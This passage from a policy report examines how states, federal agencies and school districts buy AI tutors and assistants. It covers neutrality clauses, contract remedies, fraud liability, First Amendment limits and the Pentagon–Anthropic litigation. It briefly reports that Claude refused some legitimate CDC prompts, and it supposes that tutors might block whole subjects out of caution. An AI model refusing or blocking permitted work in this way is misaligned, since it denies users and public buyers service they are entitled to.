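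The Texas payments for approved materials would give a supplier a reason to submit its tutor, but a rejection would leave it worse off than if it had not applied. The supplier would also have to meet rules written for fixed content. According to the Texas Education Agency, approved materials must cover all applicable standards and contain no factual errors. No supplier of an LLM could honestly promise that its tutor would make no factual errors.

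### Arguments for official approval

The usual argument for state textbook adoption is that small districts lack expertise, and it applies even more strongly to AI tutors. California's review panels for its 2026 reading adoption must have a majority of teachers, including at least one with experience teaching English learners and one with experience teaching pupils with disabilities. The panels also include subject experts, who must have at least a master's degree and five years' experience in their field. Few districts can afford to hire people who know how to test language models, but a state could add them to its panels.

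State reviews also have rules against private lobbying. Publishers could not discuss their products with California's reviewers from January to November 2026 except in open meetings, according to the California Department of Education's *2026 ELA/ELD Follow-up Adoption ITS*. Texas reviewers may not accept even a meal from a publisher. A district technology officer choosing an AI assistant may have no comparable restrictions.

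Consistency also matters to pupils. If one district's AI tutor explains both sides of the abortion debate and the next district's refuses to discuss it, children in the same state get different civic educations because of purchasing decisions their parents never heard about. State approval would at least set a minimum standard and give objectors a published timetable and a chance to speak before the vote.

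### Arguments against it

Textbook timetables are far too slow for language models. The South Carolina Department of Education's *2026 Call for Bids for Instructional Materials* set a deadline of March 31, 2026 for contracts that begin on June 1, 2027 and last six years. A model released on the deadline and available for 14 months, like the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed earlier, would be retired at about the time the contract began. The state also forbids publishers from piloting their products in schools during that period, to stop them from influencing districts. This is reasonable for books, which reviewers can read, but it would prevent the classroom trials that an AI tutor needs most.

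California's rules on changes would cause similar trouble. After delivering their materials on May 15, publishers could make only the corrections the board directed, and the board was to decide in November. After adoption, publishers can revise content only about every two years, for a fee. The rules allow technical upgrades that don't change the content, but a new language model changes the content of every answer.

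Official approval also gives whoever controls it more influence over what pupils hear. South Carolina's call for bids listed prohibited concepts, such as the idea that a person is inherently privileged because of race. The state was "anticipating the likely passage" of the bill that contained them. The call made exceptions for fact-based discussion of slavery, segregation and current controversies. A publisher can check a chapter against such a list, but an AI supplier that cannot predict every answer might block whole subjects to be safe, including the discussions that the exceptions were meant to protect.

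In Texas, three people judge each product's suitability, and the panel must reflect the political affiliation of the state board. The board now has ten Republicans and five Democrats, so a panel presumably has two Republicans and one Democrat. That split would reverse when the new Democratic majority takes over in January. The rule at least makes the politics visible and guarantees some disagreement on the panel. Defenders of adoption can fairly reply that suppliers make political choices too, and that voters can't vote out a supplier's staff. But a district that dislikes one supplier's choices can buy from another, whereas a statewide rejection removes the option for everyone. A change of government can also undo an approval within months, as Korea's publishers learned.

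Reviewers may be able to evaluate an assistant without reading everything it could say, much as states license teachers without hearing every lesson they will give. States check teachers' qualifications, schools observe some lessons, and somebody investigates complaints. Reviewers could similarly read an assistant's fixed parts, such as the curriculum documents and system prompt, and test a sample of its answers. However, an approval based on a sample should expire when the model changes, because a new model can change an assistant's answers more abruptly than a teacher usually changes from one year to the next.

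On balance, certification looks better than full textbook adoption. A state could test specific versions of AI tutors, publish the results and approve each version for one school year at a time, with a quick re-test after any major update. Districts could choose an approved product, or buy another after testing it themselves and publishing the results. Ordinary adoption could still cover the fixed lessons that a tutor teaches from, because reviewers can read those in full. The timetable would be demanding, and a state that cannot finish its tests within a few months would do better to share the testing with other states than to keep the same model unchanged for six years.

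## How requirements are enforced and what limits the buyer

A buyer that finds its supplier breaking a neutrality or disclosure term can rarely cancel right away. It usually has to tell the supplier what is wrong and wait for a fix, while staff or pupils still need something to use. In the United States, the Constitution also bars public buyers, but not private ones, from using a contract to punish a supplier for its opinions. Public buyers can still be selective about the product itself.

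### From a failed test to the end of a contract

Suppose the Energy Department finds that an assistant adds warnings to one party's arguments far more often than to the other's. Under paragraph (e) of its clause, the department can send the supplier a written notice with a deadline if it reasonably determines that the supplier has materially failed to comply. The supplier must then submit a plan and carry it out at its own expense. The plan can include further tests, new documentation and redoing the work.

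If the supplier misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the supplier's performance evaluation, or end the contract. Officials consult these evaluations when they compare later bids, so a bad one can lose the supplier future contracts worth more than the withheld payment.

| Remedy | Cost to the supplier | Cost to the buyer |
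|---|---|---|
| Notice and correction | Staff time and retesting | Faulty answers until the repair |
| Withheld payment | Delayed or lost income | Little, unless the supplier stops work |
| Suspension | Lost income, if the buyer pays by use | Staff or pupils lose the tool |
| Poor performance record | Weaker bids in future | Time spent documenting the failure |
| Termination | The rest of the contract, and some removal costs | A new purchase and a move to another product |

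The clause lets the department set the length of the correction period. It is unclear whether the department can withhold payment before that period ends. Paragraph (e)(1) makes compliance a condition of payment from the start, but paragraph (e)(3) mentions withholding money only after the supplier has missed its deadline. The power to suspend functions also begins only after the missed deadline. The department could tell its staff to stop using the assistant before then, but it might still have to pay for it.

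GSA's October 2026 clause allows a faster response because the government can suspend use of a model at any time, as Will reported. The supplier must also report its own material violations within 72 hours, according to Wiley's alert. The June draft would have required it to report any known breach, however trivial. A district that copies the right to suspend should specify whether it pays during a suspension.

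Trump's 2025 order told agencies that end a contract to charge the cost of removing the product ("decommissioning") to the supplier if it fails to correct a breach of the neutrality principles within a reasonable time. GSA's June draft left the maximum charge blank for each contracting officer to fill in. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that bidders could not evaluate a risk with no stated amount. It also asked for a fixed correction period, such as 30 or 60 days.

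The October clause caps the supplier's liability for these costs at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the supplier would pay at most $500,000, so if removal cost $700,000, the agency would have to pay the other $200,000. Because the cap is a percentage of the price, an agency can recover the least when the product is almost free. On an order priced at one dollar, like some of the first OneGov deals, the supplier would owe no more than 25 cents.

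Federal agencies can also end most contracts "for convenience", without proving fault. They then pay for the work done and some of the supplier's costs. In a dispute about neutrality, this will often cost less than terminating for cause. A supplier can challenge a termination for cause, and if it wins, the tribunal normally treats the termination as one for convenience. An agency with weak evidence of slant could therefore spend a year in litigation and still not recover the cost of removing the assistant. School districts do not automatically have the right to terminate for convenience, so they need to write a similar right into their contracts.

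Buyers and vendors should be able to resolve many problems without formal enforcement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that nothing in the record indicates the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

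### How a biased answer could become a fraud case

A material requirement is one important enough that breaking it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. Under OMB's neutrality memorandum, the Unbiased AI Principles are material to both a supplier's eligibility for a contract and its payment. The law on fraud against the government also uses the word "material".

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money and the falsehood is material. An invoice with correct figures can still count as false if the company hid its breach of an important term. Courts can award the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

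That last rule could matter a great deal for neutrality. The developer holds the evidence of any deliberate slant, but an engineer who has read the training instructions would earn money under the Act by reporting it.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a term material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the term was not material. A vague term also makes it harder to prove that a claim was false. But in a 2023 case against the grocery chain SuperValu, the court held that what a company believed at the time counts, not just what it could later argue a term meant. So a supplier whose staff had written that its model was biased would be in a weak position. No false-claims case about an AI assistant's neutrality appears to have reached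 a court yet.

A supplier therefore has trouble putting a price on the risk. On a hypothetical $10 million contract, the tripled loss would be $30 million if a court decided that a slanted assistant was worthless, but $1.5 million if it decided that the slant reduced the assistant's value by 5 percent. The supplier's lawyers might put the chance of losing at 1 percent or 10 percent, since nobody knows what a court would count as neutral. The expected cost could be anything from $15,000 to $3 million, before penalties and legal fees. A cautious firm would raise its price or not bid.

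The risk can also discourage testing, because a bad result is evidence that the supplier knew about the problem. Deliberate ignorance is no defence under the Act, but a firm might still prefer a short, easy test. A contract could counter this by treating a slant that the supplier finds and promptly reports as a problem to correct, not as fraud. Even without such a term, disclosure would help the supplier, because an agency that knew about the slant and kept paying would struggle to show that the breach was material.

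Secret government tests make the problem worse. Under the June draft, GSA did not have to reveal how it tested a model until it used the results to end a contract. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small technology firms, warned that companies would raise their prices to cover this risk. The group accepted that the exact questions should stay secret, but asked for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign. This would stop an official from inventing a new standard after a dispute with a supplier.

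The October clause's "reasonable efforts" wording reduces the supplier's risk, because a supplier that tested its model and kept records can defend itself even if the model turns out to be biased. The Energy Department's supplier takes on more risk because it promises to "ensure" neutral default behaviour.

### What the government may choose and what it may not punish

The First Amendment protects private speech from government control. In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the amendment probably covers an assistant's answers, either as the developer's speech or as information that users have a right to receive. He nonetheless concludes that the neutrality order is probably constitutional.

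His argument starts from the government's right to choose its own message and decide what its money buys. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services while refusing to fund those that discussed abortion. On this view, the Unbiased AI Principles are product specifications. They apply only to the models an agency buys, and the supplier can sell different models to other customers.

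The government may not use its money to control what a contractor says outside the funded work. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS had to adopt a policy against prostitution. The First Amendment also protects contractors from being punished for their general political speech, though judges must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer. The court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas trash hauler said that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The court did not decide whether the same applies to a bidder with no existing contract.

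Rozenshtein thinks the best objection is that a developer may be unable to afford separate models for the government and the public, in which case federal specifications would change the product everyone uses. He replied that the order bans only judgments that a developer encodes intentionally. This usually happens in later training, which a developer can vary between customers with some effort. He added that a supplier can also comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents.

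Neither reply works as well for the Energy Department's clause, which came after Rozenshtein wrote in August 2025, because that clause covers accidental slant and disclosure does not excuse it. A better defence of the clause is that a supplier can often meet it with a system prompt that only the department uses. The objection would be much more serious if the supplier had to retrain its public model to comply.

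He also warned that the order's merits depend on the government following it rather than using purchases "as a cudgel" against companies it considers too left-wing. A school district could make the same mistake. It can drop an AI tutor for failing a published test, but dropping one because the supplier's chief executive endorsed a candidate creates a constitutional problem. The best evidence that politics did not decide the matter is a record of every bidder's results on the same test.

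### What the textbook and library cases add

American courts have given school authorities broad freedom over teaching materials. In 2001 the Texas board rejected an environmental science textbook by Daniel Chiras after conservative groups attacked it. In *Chiras v. Miller* (2005), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a state speaks for itself when it selects textbooks. Neither the author nor a student could use the First Amendment to force the board to approve the book. If Texas rejected an AI tutor, the supplier would probably lose a similar case unless it could show that the board was punishing it for something it had said elsewhere.

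School boards' power over libraries is more contested. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students sued a New York school board that had removed books from school libraries. The Supreme Court sided with the students without a majority opinion. Three justices reasoned that a board may not remove library books simply because it dislikes their ideas. They gave the example of a Democratic board removing every book by a Republican. But they accepted that boards have more power over the compulsory curriculum than over a library, where students choose what to read.

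An AI assistant does not fit neatly into either category. An AI tutor that sets the day's exercises resembles a textbook, while a general assistant that pupils use to explore their own questions is closer to a library. If a district blocked every question about one party's candidates on the general assistant, a pupil could reasonably cite *Pico* to challenge the block.

She would probably lose in Texas. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full appeals court ruled 10–7 that library users could not use their right to receive information to challenge a Texas county's removal of 17 books. Fewer than half of the judges also considered a library's choice of books to be government speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. The law is less settled elsewhere. In 2024 the appeals court that covers Iowa doubted that the public sees the books in a school library as government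 speech.

The buyer's freedom to choose also has limits. A state that told an AI tutor to lead pupils in prayer would still face the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. But these cases leave most political slant in public assistants to be controlled through elections and contract terms. A pupil or parent who dislikes a tutor's slant will usually do better using the district's complaints process than going to court.

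### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest test of buyer power so far concerned restrictions that a supplier placed on the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

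That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

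Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

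The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On March 3 he formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

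The Pentagon could have ended its contracts or declined to renew them through ordinary procurement. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked security law. The choice mattered because the designation under that law threatened far more than Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in an archive of court cases, notes that Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

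### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. According to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026), the California case concerned a designation under a defence procurement statute, and the Washington, D.C., case concerned one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence of risk came from a single four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude, but it dropped this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

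The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this. It had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Even after the ban, officials kept negotiating a contract and told the company they were "very close". Lin also ruled that the balancing test from the trash hauler's case did not apply, but that Anthropic would have won under it too. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

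The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on September 25, by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. They held that Hegseth had complied with the supply chain law and the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

The government's case is stronger than Lin's account suggests. A military that relies on an assistant during a war needs to know it will work, and nobody can fully inspect a model to check. Anthropic trains Claude and had strong public views on how the military should use it, so an official could reasonably worry that those views might affect the model's behaviour. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic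 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same court had refused in April to pause the designation, partly because it did not want judges to manage military technology during an active conflict.

But this reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because every large model is hard to inspect and any supplier might disagree with the government about something. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

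No single court could judge both designations, so both rulings currently stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under one law but not the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

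The case did not concern the neutrality order, and no judge decided whether Claude was politically biased. Both sides accept that a public body can refuse a supplier's terms and buy from someone else, which is the useful point for most buyers. A buyer should therefore read the acceptable use policy before awarding the contract, while it is still easy to walk away. If it also wants to cut the supplier off from other customers, it needs evidence about the product that would persuade someone unaware of the dispute.

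Rozenshtein, who had defended the neutrality order, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The two positions are compatible because setting a specification for a product is different from punishing the company that makes it.

### Which suppliers might leave

GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring. This term was close to the one Anthropic had just refused, and GSA dropped it from the June draft.

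Suppliers still had many objections. Some warned that they might look for government business outside GSA's contracts, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, Will reported. Such threats are partly bargaining. The federal government is a very large customer, and big developers have lawyers who can handle a difficult clause. Firms that build on someone else's model have a stronger objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that major developers sell on standard terms and do not promise compliance to each customer separately, so an integrator could not pass its own duties on to them.

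ACT expected small firms to suffer most, because they often lack the legal staff to interpret vague terms. ACT, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also cited the Anthropic dispute as proof that arbitrary termination was a real danger. It argued that the June draft effectively barred firms from building on open-weight models, because firms cannot audit how another developer chose the training data. If that is right, the rule would have pushed small firms towards the largest closed developers and left agencies with fewer suppliers to switch to.

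The October clause removed much of this problem by dropping the ban on ideological judgments. It also lets contractors use fully open models without passing on some rules about foreign control. That exception does not cover open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data and code.

Civil liberties groups also worried about vagueness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups jointly listed the neutrality principles among their main concerns. The foundation's Corynne McSherry told Will that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand the requirements. A precise test would also help small suppliers, who could check their own products before bidding.

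There is little evidence yet that firms have left. On October 23, four days after the clause took effect, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a Maryland firm had agreed to offer agencies discounts until September 2028. One contract is not enough to establish that the clause is harmless, especially as the firm may have negotiated most of the deal before the final wording came out. Counting how many firms bid for each AI contract before and after October 2026 would be more informative.

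### What a school district can demand

A school district has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon. Suppose a district of 3,000 pupils offers $4 a pupil for an AI tutor, or $12,000 a year. If negotiating the district's special terms takes the supplier's lawyer 16 hours at $500 an hour, it costs the supplier $8,000. The supplier will probably offer only its standard contract.

If 100 such districts bought together, the contract would be worth $1.2 million, and the same legal work would cost less than 1 percent of that. The group could also share one set of test questions and one expert to run them. American districts already do something similar for privacy. Under a widely used model agreement, a supplier that accepts the terms for one district can offer them to every other district in the state, and those districts can join by signing a short form. A neutrality and disclosure agreement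 could work the same way.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that the federal General Services Administration negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted, so that contractors no longer had to negotiate on their own. State education departments could do the same for small tutoring companies, which have even less influence over developers than federal contractors do.

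Joint purchasing has some of the drawbacks of state textbook adoption. A bad choice affects every member, and a supplier that loses one large competition may leave the market. Districts with different politics may disagree on what counts as balanced. A group can limit these problems by approving at least two suppliers and agreeing only on common terms, such as access to system prompts, notice of changes, the right to re-test and a quick way to suspend the product. Each district could then choose its own supplier and subjects.

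Some useful demands cost the supplier very little, so even a small district can make them alone. It can ask for a copy of the system prompt and for a contract that it can leave at the end of any term, with a refund for the unused months. It can also pay monthly instead of yearly, so that it still has money to withhold if the AI tutor fails a test during the year.
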